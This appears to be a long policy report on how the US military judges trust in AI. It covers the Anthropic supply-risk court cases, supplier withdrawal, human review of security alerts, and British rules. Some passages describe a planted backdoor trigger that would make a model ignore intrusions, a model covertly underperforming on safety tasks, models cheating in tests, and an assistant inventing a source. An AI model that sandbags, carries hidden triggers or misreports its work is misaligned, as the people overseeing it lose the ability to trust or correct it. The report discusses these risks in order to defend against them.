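In California, Judge Lin found no "articulable basis" for believing that Anthropic would sabotage its model. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI. Its only remaining reason for singling out Anthropic was that it could not "trust" the company, largely because of what Anthropic had said in the press. Lin held that the government had punished the company for protected speech. She also found that the department had broken its own rules, which require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence. The assessment came instead from Michael, who was negotiating the contract at the time.

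The D.C. Circuit majority read the 2018 law as applying even when a company's motives are harmless. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas' view that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". In dissent, Judge Karen Henderson thought the law was aimed at deceptive acts such as sabotage and did not cover a contractor that openly enforces a restriction the government dislikes.

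The two courts' rulings on the definitions are compatible, and Katsas wrote that he had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower law. But their findings on the Pentagon's motive conflict. Lin found that it was retaliating for criticism, while Katsas found that it acted because Anthropic had refused a contract term.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Leon Panetta, a former CIA director, was among those who supported the request (Law360, *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably grant the request, because it had reversed three major rulings in favour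 of the executive since 2018.

For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems under the 2018 law. A court victory would give Anthropic the right to compete for defence work, but it would not bring its customers back, because even Lin's order lets the department choose other suppliers. The department has largely switched to them. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, quotes Michael's estimate on 10 September that 90% of the work had moved.

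### A supplier might withdraw

Michael's memorandum warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations" if the company felt that someone had crossed its limits. The Army's laptop tool isolates computers that intruders seem to have taken over. If it ran on a model that stopped during an attack, the intruders would have far more time to spread.

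Anthropic answered that a Claude model on a military system is static, and that the company cannot see what users ask it, alter it or shut it down. The two restrictions existed only in the contract. Government lawyers produced no evidence to the contrary, and they gradually dropped the claim that Anthropic could interfere with a model in use. On 17 March Michael declared it "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. His declaration a week later discussed only the risk in new versions. The government's lawyers eventually wrote that real-time access was "not DoW's true concern".

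Any company can still withdraw slowly, by letting a contract lapse or by no longer delivering new versions, and the model it leaves behind will become outdated. The department would then have months to find a replacement, whereas a sudden shutdown would give it no time.

The Pentagon also objected to how Anthropic proposed to handle exceptions. Michael said the company's leaders told him in December 2025 that the military would have to call them in real time for permission to cross either limit. No commander would want to make that call during a battle. Thayer (2026) argued more broadly, in the America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when an essential supplier keeps control over lawful uses.

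The Pentagon could have used another model for the two prohibited uses and kept Claude for the rest, including network defence. The D.C. Circuit majority accepted that Hegseth didn't have to do this and said he could make "a clean break" to avoid the delay and expense of examining every use of Claude by every major contractor. That is a reasonable argument about administrative burden, but it has little to do with whether Claude would fail in a given job.

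Depending on any single company is dangerous. In September, Michael called the Pentagon's reliance on a single model a mistake "independent of whether we had a dispute with Anthropic". So far, the forces have had to give up Claude because their own government ordered it. The order came shortly before they used the model in the war with Iran, and it gave them six months to stop using it.

### A rogue employee might corrupt a model

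According to Ma, Michael also worried that a single developer at a supplier could "poison the model" so that it became useless to the military, gave false answers on purpose or ignored instructions. Such a developer could work at any supplier, including one whose executives had accepted every term the Pentagon proposed.

Anthropic answered that others check its work. The Pentagon and the cloud companies that host Claude test each new version before anyone uses it in operations, and Anthropic neither runs nor supervises those tests. The military gets a new version only when the Pentagon decides to install it. Lin noted that the government had offered no evidence that the tests would miss a planted flaw.

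Lin was right about the evidence before her, but such tests protect less than her ruling might suggest. Suppose an employee trains a model to call every alert harmless whenever a log contains three particular words in a particular order. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows a trillion such sequences, so testers who tried a million of them at random would have a one-in-a-million chance of finding the right one. They would easily notice a model that had become worse at its job overall, but an employee who wanted to help an intruder would not corrupt it that way.

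Each new version of a model also renews the risk. Anthropic told the D.C. Circuit that it had no "back door or remote 'kill switch'". The majority replied that the company still shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". This is true, but every other company that trains a model for the Pentagon shapes its behaviour in the same way. Lin similarly pointed out that many defence suppliers could add hidden functions to ordinary software through updates if they wanted to.

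Barring one company therefore does little about rogue employees. A better protection would be a rule at every supplier that nobody acting alone can change the training data or the finished model.

### Trained-in values might make a model fail soldiers

Developers train models to behave in certain ways, including refusing some requests. Government lawyers argued that Anthropic might secretly change a future version of Claude to reflect "its moral and policy judgments". Claude might then refuse a soldier's request at a bad moment, or deliberately produce poor work that looked normal.

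The court record contains one real case of refusals, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a public health agency. In 2025 the agency was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its requests, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. The military had a different version, Claude Gov, made for national security work. Anthropic said that, apart from the argument over restrictions, its government customers had only praised Claude's performance. It also said its training makes Claude follow people's intentions more reliably.

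The government's fear is still reasonable in principle. In November 2026, OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* that one of its models had covertly done worse work on some safety tasks. This is evidence that a model's dispositions can affect its work. The Pentagon turned to OpenAI, among other companies, after the break with Anthropic, so barring Anthropic did not remove the problem.

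Open refusals are easier to manage than hidden failures, because the user sees them and can try another tool. To find hidden failures, testers could give a model the same work under different descriptions. For example, they could show an alert filter 1,000 recorded intrusions labelled as attacks on a hospital, then the same 1,000 labelled as attacks on a missile unit. If the filter caught 900 with the hospital label and 800 with the missile unit label, the difference would be far too large to be chance, and the difficulty of the alerts could not be the cause. Testers could run this test on any supplier's model without knowing anything about the company's politics.

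At the hearing in May, Katsas and Judge Neomi Rao seemed ready to accept a much looser standard. They suggested that AI's unpredictability and the government's lack of trust in the supplier were reason enough for the designation, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). Unpredictability would be an equally good reason to bar every AI company, so which ones the government bars would depend on its lack of trust. Trust would then be a matter of how officials feel about a company, and would not require justified confidence or any evidence.

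Henderson's dissent said that, under the majority's reading, whoever replaces Anthropic must agree to the secretary's demands or "risk being designated a national security threat". A supplier in that position also has less reason to tell the Pentagon that its model is bad at something. This would be a serious loss, because a supplier's warnings are one of the easiest ways to find out when a system fails.

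### Mythos and the barred supplier

On 7 April, five weeks after the designation, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, the model whose skill at exploiting software flaws alarmed officials. The government now had reason to want the model, even though it had just called Anthropic a danger to national security.

The National Security Agency (NSA), which is part of the Pentagon, got access to Mythos. Axios reported that the Commerce Department's AI testing institute also had the model, but that CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency, did not. The White House was still negotiating wider access. Lin's order cites press reports that the NSA and NASA had begun deploying Mythos, and that the White House budget office was preparing rules for other agencies' use of it.

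Less is known about the terms on which the NSA uses the model. Neither Lin's account nor the Axios report gives the limits on what the agency may do with it, or explains how its use fits with the Pentagon's order to remove Anthropic's products. Anthropic told the court that it had briefed senior officials before releasing the model to outsiders, and that it had committed substantial resources to securing critical software, at no cost to national security customers.

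Michael tried to separate the two matters on 1 May, when he called Mythos "a separate national security moment", according to the Washington Examiner's *Understanding the Pentagon’s push to become an ‘AI-first fighting force’* (2026). He said the government had to harden its networks because the model was particularly good at finding and patching weaknesses.

The NSA arguably doesn't have to trust Anthropic very much when it uses Mythos to find flaws, because an engineer can check any flaw the model reports, much as a computer can check a proof that Claude wrote. A model that helps to direct an operation needs far more trust, because often nobody can check its advice in time. But checking the flaws that Mythos reports wouldn't reveal whether a corrupted model had left others out. The NSA could reduce that risk by having a second company's model search the same programs.

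The government does not seem to have made this case in court. Lin wrote that it offered no evidence to explain why it would work on such projects with a company it considered an intolerable risk. She counted this against its claim that it feared sabotage.

Cyber Command stayed out of the argument. Brigadier General Reid Novotny, its chief AI officer, told Axios that the command was building systems that let operators switch between models regardless of who made them. He said this would work even if they wanted "an open-source made-in-China model". The command might then run a Chinese model while its department bars an American one. An open-weight Chinese model would ease the fear of withdrawal, because the developer cannot take it back once Cyber Command has a copy. But it would do little to ease the fear of a corrupted model, since the developer could be under the influence of the Chinese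 government, whose hackers the command is trying to stop.

### Several suppliers

Michael's main remedy was to buy from more companies. On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements for classified networks with SpaceX (which owns xAI, the maker of Grok), OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia, Oracle and Reflection. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told the Washington Examiner that the agreements were "a necessity" and long overdue.

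Using more suppliers makes the military less likely to lose all its models, but more likely to have at least one that is corrupted. Suppose each supplier has a 5% chance per year of withdrawing or being barred, and a 1% chance of an employee secretly corrupting its model. If these events are independent, the risks are as follows.

| Number of suppliers | Chance of losing all of them in a year | Chance of at least one corrupted model |
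|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 1% |
| 2 | 0.25% | 2% |
| 4 | 0.0006% | 4% |
| 8 | Practically zero | 8% |

The effect of a corrupted model depends on how the military uses its other models. If eight models do eight different jobs, the corrupted model's job is exposed. If two models process the same alerts, analysts can investigate wherever the results differ, which may reveal that one model is corrupted. Running both takes about twice as much computing, so it makes sense for the most important networks and probably not for office chatbots.

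The assumption of independence is doubtful, especially for withdrawals, because several suppliers might object to the same order. Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in their personal capacities, filed a brief supporting Anthropic, and a senior robotics engineer at OpenAI resigned in March over surveillance and lethal autonomy. Some of the eight companies are better known for chips or cloud computing than for models, so the Pentagon may have fewer independent models than contracts.

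A backup model is useful in an emergency only if it already works in the tool that needs it. The Pentagon expected to take about seven months to move all its classified work off Claude. Novotny's interchangeable systems would make the switch quick, but a backup for the laptop tool would still need its own tests and confidence thresholds before it was ready to use.

Michael says the change has "been great". According to him, military users of Maven, Palantir's system for intelligence and targeting, liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found Grok much faster than either. These are impressions, and they don't cover reliability. In Gray Swan's tests, Grok 4.7 cheated far more often than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. The Pentagon may be using other versions, and may get better results in its own tests. But the difference illustrates that an agreeable supplier can have an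 unreliable model.

### Contract terms, government systems and auditors

The May agreements allow "lawful operational use", in line with Hegseth's January order on contracts. Michael said on the All-In podcast, which Ma cites, that he wanted to give every supplier "the same exact terms". Such terms settle who decides how the forces may use a model. They protect the military against a company that cites its contract to refuse a use, as Anthropic did, but the company can still decline to sign the next contract.

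Contract terms also do nothing about secret changes to a model. Government lawyers weakened the case for relying on them by telling Lin's court that Anthropic might secretly alter a model whatever the Pentagon's contractual rights. Lin concluded that Anthropic could not have escaped the designation just by accepting the terms. If she is right, a contract signed by OpenAI or Google should not reassure the Pentagon much either.

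Running models on systems that the government controls is a better protection against sudden withdrawal. It was already one of the protections in place with Claude, which is why Anthropic could say it had no way to switch the model off. Trump's June directive, which calls for government approval of such shutdowns, adds a legal barrier. Government control of the systems does not help if a model was corrupted before delivery. And when a cloud company runs the computers, the military depends on that company as well.

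The newest remedy is outside inspection of the companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the first auditors may start work before they know what to check against.

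Auditors could help most with the rogue employee, whom contract terms and tests are unlikely to stop. They could check whether one person can change a model's training data unnoticed, whether the company records such changes, and whether anyone reads the record. How much they find will depend on their access and on whether a company can replace an auditor who reports bad news. The commitment is voluntary, and it doesn't cover Microsoft, Amazon, Oracle and Reflection, which make up half of the companies in the Pentagon's May agreements. It does cover Anthropic, whose models the Pentagon has barred.

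## How is trust built among operators, commanders and services?

Even a model that the Pentagon has tested and bought from a dependable supplier is useless if analysts ignore it, and dangerous if they accept everything it produces. Officials say people learn how far to rely on AI by training with it, working beside the engineers who build it, and using it every day. Research gives some support to training, particularly when it exposes people to the AI's mistakes. High usage is poor evidence of trust, and human approval gives little protection when alerts arrive faster than anyone can read them.

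### Training, engineers and everyday use

Craig Martell, a data scientist who became the Pentagon's AI chief in 2022, said in SecurityWeek's *Insider Q&A* that "we train with a technology until we develop a justified confidence". He explained this as knowing when a system works and when it might not. For example, he trusts his car's adaptive cruise control but doesn't use its lane-keeping feature, which he finds "terrible".

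This is calibrated trust, since Martell judges each function on its own performance. It is harder on a network, because a driver notices at once when the car drifts out of its lane, while analysts seldom see the intrusions that a filter discards. After a year of using the filter, they might be confident in it with little justification.

Language models worried Martell more, because people have a "natural proclivity to believe things that speak authoritatively". According to the advocacy group Public Citizen, he said in August 2023 that a chatbot advising troops on new battlefield technology had to be right 99.999% of the time. Testers would need about 300,000 correct answers in a row to show that accuracy under the 3/*n* rule.

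Cameron Stanley, who now has Martell's old job, put more weight on engineers and everyday use when he testified to a House subcommittee in May 2026. His main lesson, in Stanley (2026), *Written Statement for the Record*, came from Project Maven, which began in 2017 to find threats in drone video. Analysts were switching between eight disconnected screens, so good image recognition was not enough. The Maven team put engineers beside the analysts to study how they worked, and built the tools to fit.

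An engineer who sits with analysts can see which alerts they skip and ask why, and a test report might never include that information. But the engineer also wants people to use the tool, so the engineer's observations can't replace an independent test.

### What adoption figures show

Stanley reported that GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's general AI platform, had over 1.2 million users and over 60,000 deployed AI agents, and that more than 30,000 people had been trained. That is about one trained person for every 40 users and every two agents. He did not say how often someone must log in to count as a user, or what the training covered.

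The statement gives no error rates or test results and mentions testing only in passing, for instance in a line about a drone-swarm project. Stanley wrote that the question was "not whether it works" but how to extend it to more than three million users. As evidence, he wrote that Maven and the department's data platform had helped US forces strike more than 13,000 targets in the war with Iran. That figure does not show how many of the targets were correct.

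People can use a tool heavily without trusting it, because their superiors told them to or they have no better option. In a 2026 survey of 536 IT and security professionals by SANS, a cybersecurity training organisation, 78% said they actively used AI in their security work, up from half the year before. Help Net Security's *The best defense against AI attacks* (2026) reports that 63% also described significant shortcomings when AI detected or responded to threats, a share that had also risen.

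Even a count of how often people accept the AI's answers would not show whether they accept the right ones. Suppose two units each use AI to judge 1,000 alerts and accept 900 of its verdicts, so their usage and acceptance figures are identical. In each unit, the AI is wrong about 100 alerts. The first unit rejects exactly those 100 verdicts and makes no mistakes. The second rejects 100 correct verdicts and accepts all the wrong ones, so it makes 200 mistakes.

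### Accepting bad advice and rejecting good advice

The Pentagon's testing guidebook uses "automation bias" to mean trusting a machine either too much or too little. Psychologists usually reserve the term for relying on a machine too much, either by accepting its answer when other evidence contradicts it or by failing to act because the machine raised no alarm. They call the opposite error algorithm aversion, which means rejecting a machine's answers despite evidence that it is reliable.

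People often avoid an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey showed that people who had watched an algorithm make forecasts were less willing to rely on it than people who had not, even when they had seen it beat a human forecaster. Analysts see an alert filter make such mistakes every day, because each false alarm reaches them.

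Horowitz and Kahn (2023) ran the largest experiment on a military task, reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*. They recruited 9,000 adults, about 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia.

1. Participants learned to tell friendly from enemy aircraft by the shape of the wings and tail, and practised five times with feedback.
2. They then judged ten more aircraft, with seven or ten seconds for each and part of the aircraft hidden.
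3. In most rounds they next received advice from an AI algorithm or a human analyst. The experimenters described the adviser as either extensively tested or still under test, and made the advice right or wrong at random.
4. Participants could keep their first answer or change it.

People with the least background in AI had an estimated 20% chance of changing their answer after receiving AI advice. The chance peaked at 25% for people with a moderate background and fell to 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn concluded that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. This is plausible, but changing an answer was not always a mistake, because the advice was often right. The estimate for people with the most background is also based on few participants, as only 25 answered both questions about AI correctly.

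Participants who were better at the task also changed their answers less often after AI advice. Those who got every practice aircraft right switched about 18% of the time, compared with over 25% for those who got every one wrong. This matters for the plan to have AI take over routine alerts so that people can do harder work. Junior analysts learn on routine alerts, and without that practice they may be less able to recognise when the AI is wrong.

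In a later study, *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same task to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point in May 2025. They compared these future officers with 702 people from the original sample who were also 25 or younger and had attended university. The last three rows of the table cover the easier rounds with AI advice.

| | Cadets | Civilians |
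|---|---|---|
| Practice aircraft identified correctly | 77% | 52% |
| Followed wrong advice, as a share of all rounds | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Followed wrong advice, as an estimated share of rounds where it was wrong | 8% | 18% |
| Counted as rejecting right advice, as a share of all rounds | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The cadets were less than half as likely as the civilians to make a mistake by following the AI. They also responded more to how thoroughly the adviser had been tested, changing their answers in 8.5% of cases when it was extensively tested and 4.6% when it was still under test. The civilians barely distinguished between the two.

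The last row is probably misleading. Kahn and her colleagues concluded from it that rejecting good advice was far more common than accepting bad advice. But their 516 cadet rounds are about as many as all the easier rounds in which cadets received AI advice, so the count seems to include rounds in which the advice matched the cadet's answer. If so, a cadet who gave the right answer, received matching advice and kept the answer would count as having rejected good advice. The figures for following wrong advice don't have this problem, because a cadet could follow wrong advice only by abandoning a right answer.

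The experiment can't show that West Point's training caused the difference, because the cadets volunteered and the civilians had answered three years earlier, when AI was less familiar. But the difference remained after Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores and background in AI. Horowitz told Defense One (2026) that training against automation bias could be effective, but the cadets' training was "probably not representative of the average military right now".

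### What commanders want to know

Senior officers seem less ready to trust AI than their superiors suggest in speeches. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports an October 2023 survey of officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, from which the forces draw many of their generals and admirals. Each officer rated nine imaginary military AI systems with randomly varied features. The table gives average trust on a scale from 0 to 1.

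| Feature of the system | Average trust |
|---|---|
| Highest precision | 0.70 |
| Moderate precision | 0.59 |
| Control shared with people | 0.68 |
| Full autonomy | 0.59 |
| Subject to international regulation | 0.67 |
| Subject to US regulation | 0.66 |
| Largest number of civilian deaths | 0.47 |

Trust was about 0.09 lower with no regulation than with international regulation. It depended little on which other countries had adopted the system. One officer wrote, "I will never fully trust AI, no matter how good it is." That officer's trust is as poorly calibrated as blind faith, since no evidence could change it. But the averages suggest that most officers did respond to evidence.

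*Trust but Verify*, Lushenko's Modern War Institute summary of the work, gives the sample as nearly 100 officers and says it does not represent the US military. He put the same questions to nearly 500 trainee officers in university programmes. They were more willing than the officers to work with less accurate AI, particularly when it contributed most to the mission. If that willingness lasts, in ten years the forces may find AI easier to introduce but harder to use carefully.

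Officers in the survey read how precise a system was, whereas a real commander depends on someone to measure it. Stanley testified about how many people use GenAI.mil, but not about how precise its answers are or who checks them.

Lieutenant General Paul Stanton, who defends the Pentagon's shared networks, focuses on the people who run the AI. In September 2026 he said he would not let operators release an agent on his network unless they knew what the agent was doing, according to DefenseScoop. He asked whether they could code and whether they understood the basic rules by which computers exchange data. He feared that an agent might change a setting and cut off the radio of an infantryman under fire.

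His requirement is sensible if it means knowing which actions an agent can take and how they would affect the network, but impossible to meet if it means knowing how the model reaches each decision, because even its makers can't fully explain that. Stanton suggested forecasting an agent's effects on a "digital twin", a software copy of the network. This would help to the extent that the copy is accurate, which is hard to achieve for networks as varied as the Pentagon's.

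### Analysts working with AI on alerts

Identifying aircraft in ten seconds is very different from investigating an alert, and there are few good studies of analysts at work. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) says there is little evidence on how displays of an AI's confidence affect analysts' decisions.

The most detailed study is *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026). Two of the researchers worked for 14 months as analysts in the office that sorts a large university's security alerts. They built an AI assistant that gathered evidence about an alert and drafted the report an analyst has to file. The assistant could read the university's records but couldn't change anything on the network. From April to July 2026, six experienced analysts used it on 108 alerts they chose.

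| What the analyst kept | Share of alerts |
|---|---|
| Some or all of the assistant's text | 91% |
| Its verdict | 67% |
| Its recommended action | 69% |

The analysts therefore relied on the assistant more to collect evidence than to judge it. This was sensible, because they had information it lacked. The assistant labelled 40 alerts uncertain, and the analysts closed 26 of these as harmless. Fifteen of the 26 were caused by one kind of connection, which students often set up on their own devices but which would be alarming on a missile-warning network.

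In the first four weeks, the analysts used the assistant on only three alerts, even though its information was correct. The researchers then made it attach screenshots of the web pages and records it had consulted. By the last four weeks, analysts were using it on almost half of the office's alerts. A language model can make up a claim about a suspicious address, but separate software took these screenshots from the real pages, so an analyst could check the claim at a glance. The study had no control group, and the researchers made other improvements too, but the analysts' attitude changed abruptly.

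A screenshot proves only what was on the page. In one case, the assistant found a piece of malware mentioned in an alert's background notes, looked it up, and reported it as though it were on the university's computer. A screenshot of that search would have been genuine but irrelevant to whether the computer was infected. The analyst closed the alert as harmless. In another case, an analyst caught an invented web address by asking the assistant where it came from.

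These examples are reassuring about false alarms but not about missed attacks. The analysts closed seven of the assistant's 30 "malicious" alerts as harmless, but accepted all 38 of its harmless verdicts. Those 38 verdicts may all have been right, but nobody investigated them independently, so the study can't show whether the analysts would have noticed an intrusion that the assistant had dismissed.

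*Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) compared analysts who used a Microsoft agent to sort reported phishing e-mails with a control group who worked without it. Analysts with the agent found up to 6.5 times as many real phishing e-mails per minute, and their verdicts were 77% more accurate. Bono works for Microsoft, which sells the agent. Analysts were faster partly because the agent put the most likely threats at the front of the queue, which would raise the number found per minute even if they missed just as many overall.

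*A Unified Framework for Human AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (2025) describes analysts who at first checked everything suggested by an assistant called CyberAlly, and later stepped in only when necessary. The article attributes this change to growing trust as the assistant proved accurate, but the analysts would have behaved the same way if they had become complacent. Distinguishing between the two would require counting the mistakes they let through.

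### Human approval when there are too many alerts

Officials often present human approval as the final safeguard, but approval takes time. *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* (Fuchs, 2026) reports that large organisations receive more than 3,000 alerts a day and that many leave nearly half uninvestigated. The fastest regular user of the university's assistant took a median of 7.6 minutes per alert. At that speed, 3,000 alerts would keep about 48 analysts busy for a full shift.

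Suppose an agent recommends isolating computers, and an officer must approve each recommendation. A proper check takes five minutes and catches 90% of the agent's mistakes. When there are more recommendations than she can check, she checks some at random and approves the rest unread.

| Recommendations an hour | Share she checks | Share of the agent's mistakes she stops |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 100% | 90% |
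| 60 | 20% | 18% |
| 120 | 10% | 9% |

In all three rows, the log would record her decision on every action. Heidy Khlaaf, an AI safety engineer, similarly says in the AI Now Institute's *Generative AI is learning to spy for the US military* that a human in the loop is "not always a meaningful mitigation", because a person can't sift the thousands of data points behind some of a model's conclusions.

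The assumed 90% is also generous if the agent is usually right. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, volunteers looked for objects in cluttered pictures. They missed 7% of the objects when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only one picture in 100 did. Kahn and her colleagues cite a review of automation research that similarly found more automation bias when machines were consistently accurate than when their accuracy varied.

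A more reliable agent can therefore make its supervisor less likely to catch its mistakes. If an agent is wrong 10% of the time and the officer catches 90% of its mistakes, 1% of its actions are uncaught mistakes. If a new version is wrong 1% of the time but she catches only 70% of its mistakes, uncaught mistakes fall to 0.3% of actions. The new version is safer overall, but all of the improvement comes from the agent, and the officer's approval deserves less credit than before.

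She could use her time better by choosing what to check. If ten of the 120 recommendations concern servers and the rest concern office laptops, she can check all ten server recommendations in 50 minutes. The agent could isolate the laptops by itself, within an hourly limit and with a quick way to undo mistakes, because approving those recommendations unread would only delay them.

### Training and design that help

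One of the better-supported remedies is to let people experience the machine's failures before they depend on it. Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey tested this in *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids* (2008), with 24 people running a simulated spacecraft life-support system. Those who had seen the machine give wrong diagnoses during training later checked its advice more thoroughly. The researchers thought such training would reduce the risk of following bad advice but might not remove it. The sample was small, and the task was not cyber defence.

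The Pentagon's new compulsory AI training for cybersecurity staff, who now fill 79 roles according to Vincent, could easily include this. Mark Gorak, who oversees the cyber workforce, plans a timed test for job candidates, which could include it too because he expects them to need AI to finish. If the AI is always right in that test, the fastest way to pass is to accept whatever it produces. The testers could plant some wrong answers and mark candidates on whether they catch them, though Gorak has not said whether the test will do this.

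Design can also help prevent misplaced trust. Kahn and colleagues report that the most effective designs prompt people to verify the AI's output independently, while explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos found that designs that made people think first, for instance by asking for their own answer before showing the AI's, reduced reliance on wrong advice more than explanations did. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced this reliance most.

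The safest design may be one that people avoid, which is awkward for a department that ties future funding partly to usage. The university's screenshots are a more hopeful example because they made checking quicker instead of adding a step, so analysts could use the assistant more and still verify what it found.

People also accept a tool more readily when they can adjust it. Banstola and colleagues report that analysts at the university kept a median of 98% of the assistant's draft when they had written its instructions themselves, compared with 70% under the original instructions. This shows that the drafts suited them better, but it doesn't show whether the verdicts were more accurate. Letting analysts write their own instructions would also complicate military testing, since 30 analysts would in effect be running 30 versions of the tool.

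### Passing trust between services

The military services share networks, so an AI mistake in one can harm another. To address this, Stanton proposes making their networks more alike. In November 2026 he said that the forces could not move fast enough without a standard architecture (Harper, 2026, *DISA boss highlights need for training, standardization*). An agent that behaved well on an Army network is more likely to behave well on a Navy network with the same design, and trained operators could move between the two.

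The forces have until the end of September 2027 to reach their own target level of zero trust, the doctrine of continuous checking. Stanton warned that it "is a dream" to give a command a complicated zero-trust network without training its staff and expect them to run it well in a fight.

Stanton also described how units could share data without relying much on each other. A corps commander might accept unvetted data on the corps's own network. Stanton would allow that, but he would keep the "dirty data" off SIPRNet, the military's network for secret information, until it had passed through security controls, so that the commander's decision endangered only the corps. These controls work well against malicious software but less well against mistaken conclusions. If the corps's AI wrongly reported that there were no intruders, the controls would let the report through because the file would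 contain no malicious software.

Sharing tools and data is supposed to give everyone the same picture. Stanley described the War Data Platform as the "single source of truth" for warfighting and intelligence, and said that users of the Maven system range from forward-deployed operators to the president. Sharing should prevent arguments over whose figures are right, but it also makes agreement between services weaker evidence that the figures are correct. If two services use different alert filters that each miss 10% of intrusions independently, both will miss the same intrusion only 1% of the time, compared with 10% if they use the same filter on the same data. Each service may then take the other's lack of an alert as confirmation that there was no intrusion.

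Services can also save months by accepting each other's security approvals, which the Pentagon calls reciprocity. The service that accepts an approval still bears the consequences if the approval was wrong, so it needs to see the evidence, including which version of the system the other service tested, what kind of network it was tested on, and how it failed.

It also needs to know who was using the tool. The university's assistant was useful partly because the analysts there knew what students do on their own devices and could correct its verdicts. Another office that installed the same assistant would get its code and good record, but not the analysts. A Navy unit that accepts an Air Force approval is in the same position. Its operators would need supervised practice with the tool before they could infer much about their own results from the Air Force's.

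## How do other governments and NATO describe trustworthy military AI?

Allied forces share networks and intelligence, so they depend on AI that another government has approved under its own rules. British, Indian, Australian, Chinese and NATO officials describe trustworthy military AI in similar terms, but they differ much more over who must approve a system and what evidence that person needs. Britain has the most detailed public rules of the five and has published results from trials of AI agents that defend networks by themselves.

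### Justified trust in Britain

In its *Defence Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, published in June 2022, the UK Ministry of Defence promised to adopt AI "at pace and scale" while "demonstrating trustworthiness". In a companion policy on responsible use published the same month, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, the ministry described carrying this out as "building justified trust", which is close to the American "justified confidence". Its reasons were partly practical, as it expected that losing the trust of its personnel, allies and suppliers would slow innovation and reduce public consent.

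The policy has five principles: human-centricity, responsibility, understanding, mitigation of bias and harm, and reliability. The last four overlap heavily with the Pentagon's 2020 principles. Human-centricity goes further because it requires officials to weigh a system's effects on everyone, including the targets of military action. The ministry also argues that not using AI can be unethical if using it would lead to a better outcome.

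British policy requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that select and attack targets, but a person need not supervise them in real time. The Ministry of Defence gives the example of a ship under attack from hypersonic missiles, where the ship may have to open fire faster than anyone could react. People can still exercise control by setting limits in advance. The same reasoning applies to network defence, where people would exercise control through a list of permitted machines and an hourly limit on isolations.

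The ministry turned the principles into compulsory rules in November 2024 with Joint Service Publication 936 (JSP 936), the UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024). Its main term is dependability, meaning how far a user can rely on a system to work safely, securely and correctly in a given context. Confidence in a system must be "commensurate with the reliance placed upon it", so a tool that isolates machines needs stronger evidence than one that summarises logs. The ministry also wants training to help users "calibrate their trust". Other requirements include the following:

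- Developers define the conditions in which the system is meant to work, and show that it behaves safely outside them.
- A separate team verifies the system with data that the developers did not use.
- After an update, testers check the old behaviours as well as the new ones.
- Security staff analyse the risks of data poisoning and misleading inputs.
- If a system in use behaves outside acceptable limits, the ministry withdraws it until someone at the right level has reviewed it.

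Much of this resembles the American test manuals, but JSP 936 applies to large language models, while the Pentagon's 2024 manual on operational testing excludes generative AI. That wider coverage gives British teams limited help, because the rules state what a team must demonstrate but mostly leave the team to work out how.

JSP 936 also lets teams compare AI with whatever it replaces. Where the existing standard is acceptable, they may be able to argue that the AI is "globally at least equivalent". This guards against withholding a useful tool because it makes some mistakes. But a filter that does better overall than the analysts it replaced can still miss every intrusion that uses one technique they knew well.

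### Who signs off in Britain

JSP 936 sets the level of approval by ethical risk, which combines how bad the harm could be with how likely it is.

| Risk rating | Who approves the use |
|---|---|
| Critical or severe | The Second Permanent Secretary, a very senior civil servant, or exceptionally a minister |
| Major | A body that oversees the whole of defence, such as the committee that approves investments |
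| Moderate or minor | The organisation concerned, such as the Army, which can delegate the decision |

The rating assumes that safeguards are "in place and working as intended". Suppose the laptop tool from earlier sections would pose a severe risk without safeguards and a minor one with them. A fairly junior official could then approve it. This is reasonable if the safeguard is a gate that has been mathematically proven to keep the tool from touching anything except office laptops. It is much less reasonable if the safeguard is a filter that looks for hidden instructions, since attackers have repeatedly defeated such filters. Senior officials ought to be more involved when the evidence for a safeguard is weaker, but this rule lets a junior official approve the tool because it assumes the safeguard works.

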